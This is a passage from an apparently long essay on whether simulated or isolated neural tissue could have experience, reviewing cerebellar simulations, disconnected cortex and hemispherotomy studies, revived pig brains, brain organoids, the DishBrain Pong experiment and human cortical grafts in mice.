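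Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The simulation ran on all 82,944 nodes of the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, and took 578 seconds to simulate one second. The neurons were leaky integrate-and-fire points, and the synapses had fixed strengths.

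They also used the model to reproduce the optokinetic response, the reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene. The model had no eyes or visual scene, so the researchers fed a rising and falling current into the input cells and checked that the Purkinje cells and output cells changed their firing accordingly. The Purkinje cells' firing rates varied within the range that other researchers had recorded in animals.

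Yamaura and colleagues observe that a human-scale cerebellum simulation has 80% of the neurons of a human-scale brain simulation. Few people would call their simulation conscious, and the paper doesn't raise the question. That judgment is weak evidence that it isn't conscious, though, because it mostly reflects what people already believe about the living cerebellum.

Someone who thinks that size matters could count synapses instead of neurons, which would make the cerebellum a much weaker counterexample, though synapse count is already a crude measure of wiring. About 99% of the neurons in the cerebellar model are granule cells, and the model averages only about 79 synapses per neuron. Yamaura and colleagues mention a cortical model that ran on the same machine with 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, which is less than a tenth of the cerebellar model's neurons but over four times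 its synapses.

Most connections in the cerebellum are short, so the researchers could divide the sheet into square tiles that exchange spikes only with their neighbours. As they enlarged the model from 1,024 nodes to 40,000, the time needed to simulate one second hardly changed. The same software also scaled well with the cortical model, so this result isn't evidence that the cerebellum's parts are more independent than the cortex's.

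### Could the cerebellum have experience that nobody reports?

Cerebellar agenesis shows that a person can have experience without a cerebellum, but it doesn't rule out that the cerebellum has experience of its own. If yours had some dim experience, you couldn't report it, because what you say depends on what reaches your cerebral cortex. You also wouldn't miss that experience if you had no cerebellum, so the clinical evidence would look the same as it does now.

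A person's ability to remain conscious without a brain structure doesn't show that the structure has no part in experience. Surgeons sometimes remove one cerebral hemisphere from a child with severe epilepsy, and the child remains conscious whether they remove the left or the right. If being dispensable ruled out a part in experience, neither hemisphere would have one, which is absurd.

Defenders of the argument can reply that there is no sign of experience in the cerebellum, and that if we take unreported experience seriously there, we should also consider it in the spinal cord and the nerves of the gut. This is a reason to keep the probability that the cerebellum is conscious low, but not a strong one, because even a conscious cerebellum couldn't show the signs people usually look for, such as speech and deliberate choice, on its own.

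They can also point to patients with cerebellar lesions, who, as Lemon and Edgley describe, have to correct their posture and movements continually and consciously. A healthy cerebellum makes these corrections without the person noticing, so elaborate neural processing can evidently happen without adding to that person's experience. A critic will answer that even if the person doesn't feel this processing, something else might.

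The wiring explanation is a better reply because it gives a reason to deny experience that doesn't depend on reports from the cerebellum. But the theories behind it were developed from cases in which people could report, and their defenders often cite the cerebellum as support. It would be circular to use these theories to prove that the cerebellum is unconscious and then count its unconsciousness as evidence for them. They need independent evidence, such as comparisons between wakefulness and deep sleep.

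Welfare also requires valence. In the cerebellum, the climbing fibres' error signals come closest to negative valence, although an error in eye movement is very different from pain. Yamaura and colleagues left the retinal-slip error signal out of their eye-movement simulation, and the model had no plasticity, so it couldn't have learned from errors even with that signal. These omissions make suffering in their simulation even less likely.

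### Emotion and thought

The cerebellum does more than coordinate movement. *The Role of the Cerebellum in Cognition and Emotion* (Schmahmann, 2010) traces the history of Schmahmann's "dysmetria of thought" hypothesis. Dysmetria is the misjudging of movements, as when a hand overshoots a cup. His hypothesis is that the cerebellum regulates thought and emotion much as it regulates movement, so damage to it can disrupt them in a similar way.

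Fiez and Stoodley describe two-way connections between the outer parts of the cerebellum and the cortical networks for thinking and feeling. They call the cerebellum more of a "critical supporting actor" than the star. In language, cerebellar damage disturbs the timing of speech and the processing of sentences but doesn't cause aphasia, the loss of language itself. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) describes a 48-year-old man whose emotional development, movement and thinking were severely delayed in childhood but improved over the years.

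Researchers disagree about how much of this is a direct effect. Lemon and Edgley warn that poor movement can lower scores on cognitive tests, and that a person who has to concentrate on standing upright has less attention for other tasks. Fiez and Stoodley think researchers apply a double standard, demanding stronger evidence to call activity cognitive in the cerebellum than in the cortical areas it works with.

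Some specialisation in the cerebellum develops even without the part of the cortex it usually works with. *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs*, a brain-imaging study, describes two people, one missing most of the left temporal lobe and the other the entire left cerebral hemisphere. In both, the right side of the cerebellum, which normally works with the left side of the cortex, still responded to language. Both people had a working right hemisphere, so this doesn't show what an isolated cerebellum can do.

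These findings suggest that the cerebellum affects what a person feels, but they don't show that feelings occur in it. It could enable or modify an emotion whose neural basis lies elsewhere, in which case an isolated cerebellum would have no emotion to shape. For a modeller, the concern would arise when connecting the cerebellum to a simulated brain that already had experiences, because it could make those experiences better or worse even if it could never have produced them alone.

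### Choosing by wiring

An ethics rule based on neuron count would rank the risk of experience in fragments incorrectly. It would flag the cerebellum model run on the K computer long before the tiny Blue Brain column, even though the column has far more mutual excitation for its size. A modeller who wants to start with safer structures has better reason to pick a retina or a cerebellum than a block of cortex. The rat CA1 model, whose loops run mostly through inhibitory cells, probably belongs in between.

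The wiring in the program matters, whatever the modeller calls the region. CerebroSim's cerebellum, for instance, appears to use the same generic microcircuit as its cortex. If it lacks the one-way wiring of a real cerebellum, the argument from agenesis gives little reason to think it has no experience. The wiring also changes when modellers join parts. Yamaura and colleagues say that their software can connect the cerebellum to models of the thalamus and motor cortex, and the combined system has long loops that the cerebellum alone lacks.

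The people and elephants in these comparisons all have billions of neurons outside the cerebellum, so the comparisons provide no evidence about the smallest number that could support experience. They therefore don't show that small fragments are safe to emulate.

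## What happens in living cortex that is cut off from the rest of the brain?

Sandberg's precautionary rule is to judge a simulated block of cortex by what the same block of living tissue would experience with its connections cut. Physiologists and surgeons have isolated pieces of living cortex ranging from a thin slice to an entire human hemisphere. Most of these pieces produce slow waves like those of deep sleep, which is some evidence that they experience little or nothing. This is weaker evidence about simulations, because modellers often drive the simulated neurons in a way that prevents such waves.

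### Slices and slabs

A slice of cortex in the salt solution that physiologists traditionally use is mostly silent. Sanchez-Vives and McCormick (2000), in *Cellular and network mechanisms of rhythmic recurrent activity in neocortex*, put slices of ferret cortex in a solution that mimicked the mix of ions around cells in a living brain. The slices spontaneously generated a rhythm of less than one cycle per second. In each cycle, the neurons alternated between an "up" state, in which many fired, and a "down" state, in which nearly all fell silent. The up state seemed to begin in layer 5, where pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons) excite one another, and to spread from there, while inhibitory cells limited it.

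The same slow oscillation occurs in deep sleep, and the cortex can produce it largely on its own. According to a review, *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks*, the oscillation persisted in anaesthetised cats after damage to the thalamus and to the fibres that join the two hemispheres.

Slabs are larger than slices and stay inside the animal. The experimenter slides a knife under a patch of cortex and cuts its connections, but leaves the blood vessels on the surface intact. Bayne and colleagues describe the slabs that Igor Timofeev's team made in cats. The 10 by 6 millimetre slabs were active only sporadically, about once every 10 to 30 seconds (0.03 to 0.1 Hz). A 30 by 20 millimetre slab, roughly a whole fold of cortex, produced a sleep-like oscillation near 1 Hz.

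Timofeev's team attributed the effect of size to chance events at synapses. A synapse occasionally releases a little transmitter even when no spike has arrived. Usually nothing follows, but sometimes enough of these small inputs reach one neuron together to make it fire, and the activity spreads to its neighbours. A larger piece has more neurons that can start a burst this way, so it bursts more often and more regularly. The team estimated that the small slab had 10 million neurons and the large piece 100 million, and their model predicted average waits of 24 and 4.9 seconds between bursts. Ten times as many neurons shorten the wait only about fivefold because the tissue needs time to recover after each burst.

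On these estimates, the small slab was close to the minimum size for spontaneous activity. The original Blue Brain column has about 1/300 as many neurons, so a living block of that size, cut off inside an animal, would probably be silent nearly all the time. Slices oscillate despite being small, so the chemistry of the surrounding fluid also matters.

In *The Impact of Cortical Deafferentation on the Neocortical Slow Oscillation*, Lemieux, Chen and colleagues (2014) found that isolating a slab of cortex in a cat's brain at first sharply reduced both slow and fast oscillations. The slow oscillation nearly recovered after 30 hours and persisted for weeks, but the faster activity did not recover in the same way.

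The early slab recordings can't separate the effects of isolation from those of anaesthesia. Timofeev's cats were under an anaesthetic that also produces slow waves in intact cortex, and the drug would have reached the slabs through the blood. Researchers therefore needed isolated cortex in someone who was awake.

### An isolated hemisphere in an awake child

When a child's severe epilepsy starts in one damaged hemisphere, surgeons now usually disconnect the hemisphere rather than remove it. In this operation, called a hemispherotomy, they cut the fibres that connect the hemisphere to the thalamus, the brainstem and the other hemisphere, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. Seizures can then no longer spread from the disconnected hemisphere, and the other one still supports an ordinary waking life.

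The disconnected hemisphere can't contribute to anything the child says or does. It also receives almost no information from outside, although some patients keep a pathway from the olfactory bulb, which handles smell. Bayne and colleagues mention that a few connections through the hypothalamus and the optic chiasm may also survive. If such a hemisphere had experiences, it would be close to a perfect island of awareness.

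Isolation alone doesn't rule out experience in the disconnected hemisphere. People who dream, and some patients under the anaesthetic ketamine, have vivid experiences while almost completely disconnected from their surroundings. The hemisphere has also spent years as part of a person with a body, which makes it more likely to have experiences than a slab or a slice. If even this much mature human cortex has no experiences when isolated, smaller pieces in a similar state are unlikely to have any.

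In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) compared electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure voltages through electrodes on the scalp, from 10 children before and after surgery. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region spanning the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes of one hemisphere in three. The children were awake during the recordings, and some watched cartoons. The second recording was made 7 to 35 months after surgery. A neurologist removed all stretches with epileptic discharges, leaving at least three minutes of ordinary background activity per recording.

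After surgery, the power of slow waves between 0.5 and 2 Hz rose over the disconnected cortex in all 10 children. The opposite hemisphere, which had lost its links to the disconnected cortex but kept its connections to the thalamus and brainstem, showed no statistically significant rise. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the slowing comes mainly from the loss of subcortical input.

### The spectral exponent

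Slow waves alone are a crude measure, since their size depends partly on how much cortex lies under the electrodes. Colombo and colleagues therefore also calculated the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly EEG power declines from slow frequencies to fast ones. If $P(f)$ is the power at frequency $f$, the background of an EEG roughly follows

$$P(f) \approx A f^{\beta}, \qquad \log P(f) \approx \log A + \beta \log f.$$

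The second form is a straight line, and its slope $\beta$ is the spectral exponent. The researchers plotted power against frequency on logarithmic axes from 0.5 to 20 Hz, discarded the peaks that regular rhythms produce, and fitted a line to the rest. If the exponent is −2, power at 10 Hz is a hundredth of power at 1 Hz, and if it is −3, a thousandth. The more negative the exponent, the more slow activity dominates. Multiplying the signal by a constant changes $A$ but not $\beta$.

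In earlier studies of people, the exponent distinguished waking from deep sleep, general anaesthesia and the vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes but show no behavioural signs of awareness. It also detected consciousness in people who were unresponsive, such as those dreaming under ketamine, which matters here because the isolated hemisphere can't respond either.

Colombo and colleagues compared the children's values with those from 44 children without neurological problems, who had napped during an EEG. Sleep without rapid eye movements has three stages, from N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest. Before surgery, the damaged hemisphere already had values near those of N1. After surgery, its average was between those of N2 and N3. The exponent became more negative in all 10 children, and nine of the 10 post-surgery values were outside the range for waking. The connected hemisphere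 stayed closest to waking throughout.

Activity in the isolated cortex only partly resembled sleep. The cortex produced no spindles, the brief bursts of faster waves that the thalamus generates during normal sleep. Its slow waves were also smaller than those of N2 and N3 sleep, and each lasted longer. Without a thalamus to synchronise them, distant patches of cortex may start their waves at different times.

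### How much does a sleep-like EEG show?

Colombo and colleagues say that the pattern is consistent with absent or reduced awareness. When recordings from inside the brain show slow waves, cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent. These silences could plausibly reduce awareness by interrupting the long chains of interaction that many researchers think consciousness requires. The kind of wave may also matter. Sleepers are more likely to report no experience after small, shallow waves that arise within the cortex than after large, steep ones that seem to depend on signals from the thalamus and brainstem. The waves in isolated cortex look more like the small, shallow kind, although the researchers want recordings with more electrodes to confirm the resemblance.

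But people often do experience something in deep sleep. Colombo and colleagues cite three studies that repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep. The sleepers reported no experience in 22% to 50% of cases, and otherwise described a dream or had a vague sense of having dreamed. A recent survey puts the share with no experience in N3 at around 70%. If the comparison with ordinary sleep holds at all, a hemisphere whose EEG lies between N2 and N3 could therefore have a substantial chance of some experience.

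People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss small areas of waking-like activity, which electrodes inside the brain have detected during sleepwalking and similar states. One recent case, however, is evidence against experience in isolated cortex. After surgeons isolated part of a patient's frontal lobe, electrodes inside it recorded burst suppression, a pattern of short bursts separated by long silences that doctors usually see in very deep anaesthesia or coma.

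The recordings were also short, and nobody recorded the children asleep. An isolated hemisphere might have cycles of its own, with more active periods that a few minutes of EEG would miss. An island of awareness therefore remains possible, but these gaps aren't evidence for one.

### Brain scans of isolated hemispheres

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) initially gives a different impression. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in neural activity by a few seconds. When a person rests in the scanner, the signal rises and falls together in certain groups of regions, and researchers call each group a network. One of these, the default-mode network, is more active during daydreaming and remembering, so it's a natural place to look for experience that doesn't depend on the senses.

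Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two boys about three years after surgery. Activity in each boy's two hemispheres was almost uncorrelated (0.09 and 0.03, compared with medians of 0.50 and 0.75 in healthy children of similar ages). But the default-mode network and five other networks were still recognisable within the disconnected hemisphere, despite reduced blood flow.

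They then applied a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to each of the older boy's hemispheres. They had trained it on scans of 45 adults with severe brain injuries who were either vegetative or minimally conscious, meaning that they showed some signs of awareness but couldn't communicate. The program gave the isolated hemisphere a 0.65 probability of being minimally conscious and the connected one 0.96. "Minimally conscious" is plainly wrong for the connected hemisphere, since the boy attended an ordinary high school and knew three languages, but the program had no category for normal consciousness. The result for the isolated hemisphere is also unclear, because it lies nearer the vegetative patients in a plot in the paper. Blauwblomme and colleagues call the classification indicative only.

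A larger study has since also found that networks persist after isolation. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy controls. They could examine the isolated hemisphere in only 8 of the 26 patients, whose damage covered less than a tenth of the default-mode network. In these hemispheres, activity near the back of the midline still rose and fell with activity at the front, in the medial prefrontal cortex, as it does in healthy people.

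In a healthy brain, some regions outside the default-mode network become less active as the network becomes more active. This opposing relationship was much weaker in the isolated hemispheres. Bauer and colleagues suggest that if these hemispheres are conscious at all, their level of consciousness may be lower than in normal waking.

The scans also have technical problems. Blauwblomme and colleagues found an apparent link between the younger boy's isolated cortex and his cerebellum, though the surgeon had cut the connections. The link disappeared when they removed the signal of a large vein, so shared blood flow had produced it. The networks within the hemisphere remained after the same correction. Bauer and colleagues had to blur their images slightly, which may have spread some signal from the healthy side across the midline. Their isolated hemispheres showed no significant correlation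 with the connected ones, which is some evidence that the blurring did not spread much signal. But with only eight hemispheres, the study could easily have missed moderate differences from the controls.

### How both methods can be right

EEG and fMRI measure activity on very different timescales. Bauer and colleagues kept only fMRI fluctuations between 0.009 and 0.08 Hz, which take from about 12 seconds to nearly two minutes per cycle, while Colombo and colleagues analysed EEG activity between 0.5 and 20 Hz. Suppose two regions of an isolated hemisphere both produce slow waves about once a second, and these waves grow and shrink together over half a minute. fMRI would then detect a network, the EEG would resemble deep sleep, and both results would be correct. This coordination is plausible because the surgeon leaves the long fibre bundles inside the hemisphere intact.

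The two sets of results therefore don't contradict each other. They also come from different patients, because none of the three groups recorded both EEG and fMRI from the same isolated hemisphere after surgery.

Bauer and colleagues regard default-mode activity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it is necessary. Psychedelic drugs can disrupt the default-mode network while people have vivid experiences, and the network can persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma. If so, finding the network in an isolated hemisphere changes the probability that the hemisphere has experiences very little. The EEG deserves more weight because it tracks differences between conscious and unconscious states more closely.

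Both methods record only the tissue's spontaneous activity. A more direct test would stimulate the isolated cortex and measure how complex its response is, as the perturbational complexity index does. All three groups recommend such work, but stimulating a seizure-prone hemisphere carries risks. Even a clear sign of experience wouldn't show what the experience was like, or whether it was pleasant or unpleasant.

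### Pig brains after death

According to Bayne and colleagues, in 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and his team took whole brains from pigs up to four hours after death and connected them to BrainEx, a system that supplied oxygen and nutrients. Circulation through small vessels and many functions of individual cells resumed and continued for several hours. Some synapses were spontaneously active. The team saw no sign of coordinated activity across the brain, and the EEG was flat.

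The flat EEG doesn't show that such a brain is incapable of experience, because the solution contained a substance that inhibits neural activity and might have silenced a brain that could otherwise have produced organised activity. Earlier researchers had kept guinea pig brains alive at low temperatures without such blockers, and signals still travelled through chains of several synapses. Bayne and colleagues say that if repeating the pig experiment at body temperature without the blocker produced organised activity, the question of an island of awareness would arise immediately.

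A pig brain in this condition would also retain its thalamus and brainstem, which an isolated hemisphere lacks. The blocker was the most important part of the experiment for welfare, because it made activity that might support suffering much less likely.

### Artificial input in simulations

Isolated cortex appears to slow down mainly because it has lost its subcortical input. Modellers can replace that input with artificial background input, which keeps the neurons in the Blue Brain column and the Potjans and Diesmann column firing irregularly, with no regular alternation between activity and silence.

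Cortical neurons cut off from their usual input have more negative voltages and slower rhythms. *Common resting brain dynamics indicate a possible mechanism underlying zolpidem response*, which concerns people with severe brain injuries, puts neurons in isolated slabs at about −70 millivolts, with activity near 1 Hz. In the connected cortex of an awake animal, neurons average between −65 and −55 millivolts, and rhythms of 8 to 12 Hz dominate. Adding enough excitatory input to an isolated column to raise its neurons by about 10 millivolts therefore removes one of the main differences between isolated and waking tissue.

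A change inside the cells can have the same effect. *Sleep waves in a large‐scale corticothalamic model* describes a simulated column that was first tested without a thalamus, to see whether it could generate the slow oscillation. When the neurons' potassium leak was set low, the column instead produced irregular, low-amplitude activity, broadly like a waking EEG. This leak makes a neuron's voltage more negative, and acetylcholine reduces the leak in a living brain.

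Bayne and colleagues raise the possibility that replacing the lost input to a living isolated hemisphere might restore its excitability and perhaps some form of consciousness. If so, a column given waking-like input resembles a hemisphere whose input has been replaced, and we can infer little about it from the slow waves in the Milan children.

This is an inference from separate studies of living tissue and simulations. None of them tested it directly, and it doesn't apply to every model. The 32-area macaque model was meant to reproduce the state of a lightly anaesthetised monkey, and the 2026 version of the Blue Brain column produced slow oscillations until simulated acetylcholine suppressed them. A column in a slow-wave state is a much closer match for an isolated hemisphere.

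Waking-like firing is not enough to make a column conscious. If slow waves prevent experience by interrupting interactions between neurons, eliminating them removes one obstacle, but the column may still lack other things that experience needs. A column is also much smaller than a hemisphere.

A laboratory could keep its simulated column comparable to the living tissue by running it without driving input or in a slow-wave state. That would suit some studies of sleep, but a modeller studying how cortex responds to touch or sight usually needs a waking-like state. Anyone who cites sleeping hemispheres as evidence that a simulated column is safe should therefore check whether the column's neurons fall silent together. This is easy because the program already records every spike.

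## What have brain organoids and cultures trained in a dish shown?

Slices, slabs and disconnected hemispheres come from brains that developed inside an animal or a person. Researchers can also grow nervous tissue from stem cells, and this tissue was never part of a brain. In one way it is more like a simulated column than a slice is, because someone has built the circuit from scratch and has to decide what to connect to it.

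### Growing an organoid

A brain organoid is a three-dimensional cluster of tissue, grown from stem cells, that resembles part of the brain. To make one, a researcher usually takes skin cells from a donor and reprograms them into stem cells, which can turn into almost any type of cell. Stanford Medicine Magazine's *Here come the assembloids* reports that Sergiu Pașca of Stanford University found in 2011 that stem cells suspended in a flask multiply into round clumps, which he could then guide to develop some features of the cortex. The finished organoids are about 4 millimetres across.

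Organoids lack a working blood supply, so oxygen has to soak in from outside, which limits their growth. According to *Neuromechanobiology*, their nerve fibres also have little myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals. An organoid in a dish gets no input from senses and controls no muscles. Most organoids model a single brain region, so they lack long-distance input from other regions.

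Brain organoids develop only roughly as normal brains do. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* cites cortical organoids whose gene activity after two and a half months resembled that of a fetal brain 19 to 24 weeks after conception. It leaves open whether networks without input and output can mature fully. In mouse organoids, some of the stem cells that produce cortical neurons do so too early, according to The Transmitter's *Hasty stem cells highlight limits with cortical organoids* (2026).

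### Rhythms like a premature baby's

These organoids resemble human cortex at around the age when its neurons begin to fire. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* describes slices of fetal cortex in which researchers detected no spikes at 23 weeks of gestation. At 26 weeks, neurons in the deeper layers could fire and were receiving signals from other neurons.

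In 2019, Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and their colleagues published ten months of weekly recordings from cortical organoids placed on arrays of tiny electrodes. The organoids' firing rate, bursts and synchrony kept increasing. The team also found nested oscillations, in which a fast rhythm is stronger at one point of each slow wave and weaker at another. According to *Progress of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Technologies to Understand Genetic Epilepsy*, the team's experiments with drugs showed that both excitatory and inhibitory neurons help to produce these oscillations.

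Very premature babies have nested oscillations too. According to *Long-Range Temporal Correlations in the EEG Bursts of Human Preterm Babies*, their EEG consists of strong bursts, in which fast waves ride on large slow ones, separated by long periods of very low activity. Trujillo's team trained a program to estimate a premature baby's age from a dozen features of its EEG, such as how often bursts occurred, using recordings from 39 babies. When they applied the program to the organoids, its estimates rose as the organoids got older, which suggests that these features change similarly in organoids and premature babies.

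This is much weaker than it sounds. The program could only output an age, so it would have assigned one to any recording, even one unlike a baby's. The measurements also differ. Scalp electrodes pick up activity from a wide area of cortex through the skull, while the array touches part of a tiny ball of cells.

Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability*, found from premature babies' responses to touch that the cortex becomes less excitable for a short time after a spontaneous burst. If this is what separates the bursts, a young network whose neurons excite one another could produce the pattern of bursts largely by itself. An organoid would then share a local property of the baby's cortex without having the baby's thalamus, brainstem or body. Researchers also disagree about whether babies born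 that early are conscious, so even a perfect match wouldn't settle whether an organoid is conscious.

*Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids* reports theta rhythms in other organoids, with some neurons firing at fixed points in the cycle. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* advises treating such activity as immature and simplified. Slices of ferret cortex also generate rhythms, so it seems that small pieces of recurrent tissue often produce organised oscillations without outside input.

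### DishBrain

In 2022, Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company, and his colleagues reported that neurons in a dish could get better at a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which a paddle returns a ball. They called the system DishBrain.

1. The researchers took cortical cells from mouse embryos, or grew neurons from human stem cells, and spread roughly 800,000 cells on a chip a few millimetres wide. The chip had about 26,000 electrodes and could record from about 1,000 at a time.
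2. They designated one area of the chip as sensory and another as motor. These labels only determined where the program stimulated the cells and where it measured their activity.
3. Eight electrodes in the sensory area conveyed the ball's position. The choice of electrode gave its height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, gave its distance.
4. The program compared the activity in parts of the motor area assigned to "up" and "down" and moved the paddle accordingly.
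5. When the paddle hit the ball, the sensory electrodes all delivered the same brief burst of pulses. When it missed, they delivered pulses at random times and places for four seconds, and then the ball started again.

The fifth step is based on the free energy principle of neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of Kagan's co-authors. According to this principle, living systems act to keep their sensory input predictable. The neurons should therefore change their activity in ways that avoid the random pulses, even without a reward.

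Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers compared the first five minutes with the rest. Rallies became longer in cultures that received both kinds of feedback. They did not become longer when a miss led only to a pause and a restart, or when the ball carried on whether or not the paddle hit it. The team also tested the game with the paddle controlled by kidney cells, by chips without cells, and by cultures that received no information about the ball.

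The improvement was statistically clear but small. Trained cultures still returned the ball only about once, on average, before missing, and the researchers found no robust learning from one session to the next. BrainFacts (2022) summarised the work as having "taught neurons in a dish to play Pong", which suggests much more skill than the cultures showed.

There is also a simpler explanation than a drive towards predictability, and it doesn't require the culture to prefer anything. The feedback for a miss was stronger and lasted far longer than for a hit. Perhaps the long, random stimulation disturbs synapses and the short burst has little effect on them. A culture would then drift between patterns of activity and remain longest in those that happened to hit the ball. In 2001, Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom trained cultures by a similar method, switching off the stimulation whenever the neurons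 gave the desired response.

### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues used the word "sentience" in their paper's title and defined it as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. This definition does not refer to feeling, as the sense used in debates about welfare does.

In 2023, Fuat Balcı and many other neuroscientists objected in the same journal that the experiment did not support claims of sentience or intelligence. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had stated their definition and had not claimed that the cultures were conscious. They saw the dispute as evidence that the field needs an agreed vocabulary.

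The critics have the better case about the word, because few readers of a title will look up a technical definition, and this one is loose enough to cover many simple adaptive devices. But the dispute matters less for welfare after the reply, which shows that neither side thinks the experiment demonstrated feeling.

The spinal cord gives us a reason to doubt that learning from feedback is a warning sign of experience. James Grau's team showed that a rat's spinal cord, cut off from the brain, can learn to keep a leg raised to avoid shocks, and most people don't think the cord suffers when it does this. Anyone who treats DishBrain's much weaker learning as evidence of experience should probably worry about the cord as well.

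Later experiments have used better training. Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, connected mouse cortical organoids to a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. When an organoid did poorly, an algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate based on what had helped before. Organoids trained this way improved more than those given random stimulation or none, and the improvement disappeared when the researchers blocked the receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter. This is better evidence that synapses changed, though much of the skill may come from the algorithm that chose the training.

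Companies now sell access to such tissue. In 2025 Cortical Labs launched the CL1, a box that keeps human neurons alive on a chip for up to about six months and lets customers program their stimulation. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out organoids over the internet, and its system can release dopamine onto them as a supposed reward. But the organoids, like the Blue Brain column, have no reward system that would make the dopamine good for them. These commercial systems matter for welfare mainly because they increase the number of cultures and make them available to customers who may not have had their work reviewed by an animal or stem-cell committee.

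### A pain pathway made of four organoids

Researchers can also join organoids that resemble different regions of the nervous system into an assembloid. In 2025, Pașca's laboratory joined four to model the human ascending sensory pathway, which carries signals about touch, temperature and injury from the body to the cortex. The organoids resembled, in order, the clusters of sensory neurons beside the spinal cord, the part of the cord that receives their signals, the thalamus and the cortex. When the researchers placed them in a row, the organoids grew connections in that order.

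The team then applied chemicals that activate pain-sensing neurons, including capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, and saw a coordinated response along the assembloid. The four parts were also active in synchrony without stimulation, and this synchrony depended on a sodium channel called NaV1.7. People without a working version of this channel can't feel pain, and assembloids without it were less synchronised. A variant that causes extreme pain in people made the assembloids too synchronous.

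Pașca denies that any of the assembloids, including the second kind, feel pain, because other centres in the brain have to process the signals before they become unpleasant. Researchers usually associate the unpleasantness with the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex, the amygdala and parts of the brainstem, and the assembloid has none of these. Evidence from some patients supports the distinction between feeling pain and being bothered by it. After surgeons damage the cingulate cortex to treat chronic pain, patients may report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them much.

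These patients still have the rest of a brain, so they can't show what a sensory pathway would feel like on its own. But an assembloid is tiny, immature and incomplete, and this combination makes suffering in it very unlikely. A modeller could follow the same plan by simulating the pathway for injury signals and leaving out the regions suspected of making pain unpleasant. Adding one of those regions would then be the step that calls for review, and neither stem-cell biology nor software prevents it.

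### Human cortex in a mouse

Transplanted organoids gain the blood supply, sensory input and muscles they lack in a dish. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) placed human organoids in the cortex of newborn rats. The grafts received input from the thalamus and responded to touch on the rats' whiskers. Activating the human neurons with light could also drive the rats to seek a reward. The National Eye Institute reports that human organoids in mice have responded to visual stimuli much as the surrounding tissue did.

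The rat's own neurons limited these grafts. Human neurons develop about 20 times more slowly, so the rat neurons filled most of the space and formed most of the connections first. To remove this competition, Pașca's group engineered mice that grow only 2% of their cortex and lack most of the hippocampus, as they reported in *Nature* in September 2026. The researchers injected about four human cortical organoids into the empty space within a few days of each mouse's birth, and the tissue took hold in about 90% of cases, according to Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'*.

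After three months, human tissue made up about 92% of the volume of the mice's cortical tissue. It contained blood vessels and had extended fibres through the brain and into the spinal cord (Starr, 2026, *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened*). It never formed the layers of a normal cortex, and after six months it was about as mature as human fetal cortex around the middle of pregnancy. But it contained cells like von Economo neurons, an elongated type that researchers had struggled to produce in a dish.

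Mouse neurons also connected to the graft, and recordings in awake mice showed organised bursts of activity across it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich says that the study documents the graft's cellular and anatomical integration well, but not its functional integration, and that the graft's activity resembles that of developing tissue.

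The mice without a graft could move around, see, hear and smell, and Pașca says that a casual observer couldn't tell them from normal mice. In tests, they had a slightly cautious gait, poorer memory for new places and some deficits in social behaviour. WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that mice with a graft did better on memory tasks and in interactions with other mice, though Move the Needle's *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (2026) mentions remaining differences in coordination and spontaneous behaviour.

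The human neurons may have caused the improvement by processing information, but the graft might also have helped by supplying growth factors or supporting the tissue around it. The Citizen's *Here's how Stanford scientists got human brain tissue to thrive in mice* reports that five hours of low oxygen badly damaged the human tissue, and that the mice then had trouble walking steadily. Normal mice and mice without a graft were almost unaffected. The graft therefore affects movement in some way, but an injured graft could disturb a mouse's gait even if a healthy one contributed nothing to it.

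In New Atlas' *Hybrid human-mouse brain created in landmark lab experiment*, Bryce Vissel of St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney proposes a better test, which is to activate or silence the graft and see whether the mouse's perception, learning or behaviour changes. A change would show that the human tissue is involved in what the mouse can do, but not that the tissue has experiences of its own or makes the mouse's experiences richer.

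Pașca reports no new abilities in the mice so far and attributes this partly to the graft's immaturity. He considers the same experiment in monkeys unjustified at present. Lavazza (2026) discusses these mice as a case for medical ethics in *When sentience becomes a moving target*. Because the graft keeps maturing, a welfare assessment made soon after the transplant may be out of date months later.

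Most modellers start with the cortex, whereas these mice had almost everything except the cortex before they received the human tissue. They had a working brainstem, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch treats as a warning sign in organoids, and nobody would regard mice without the graft as safe to mistreat. Leaving out the cortex is therefore not an obvious way to keep an emulation below the threshold for suffering.

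### From living tissue to simulations

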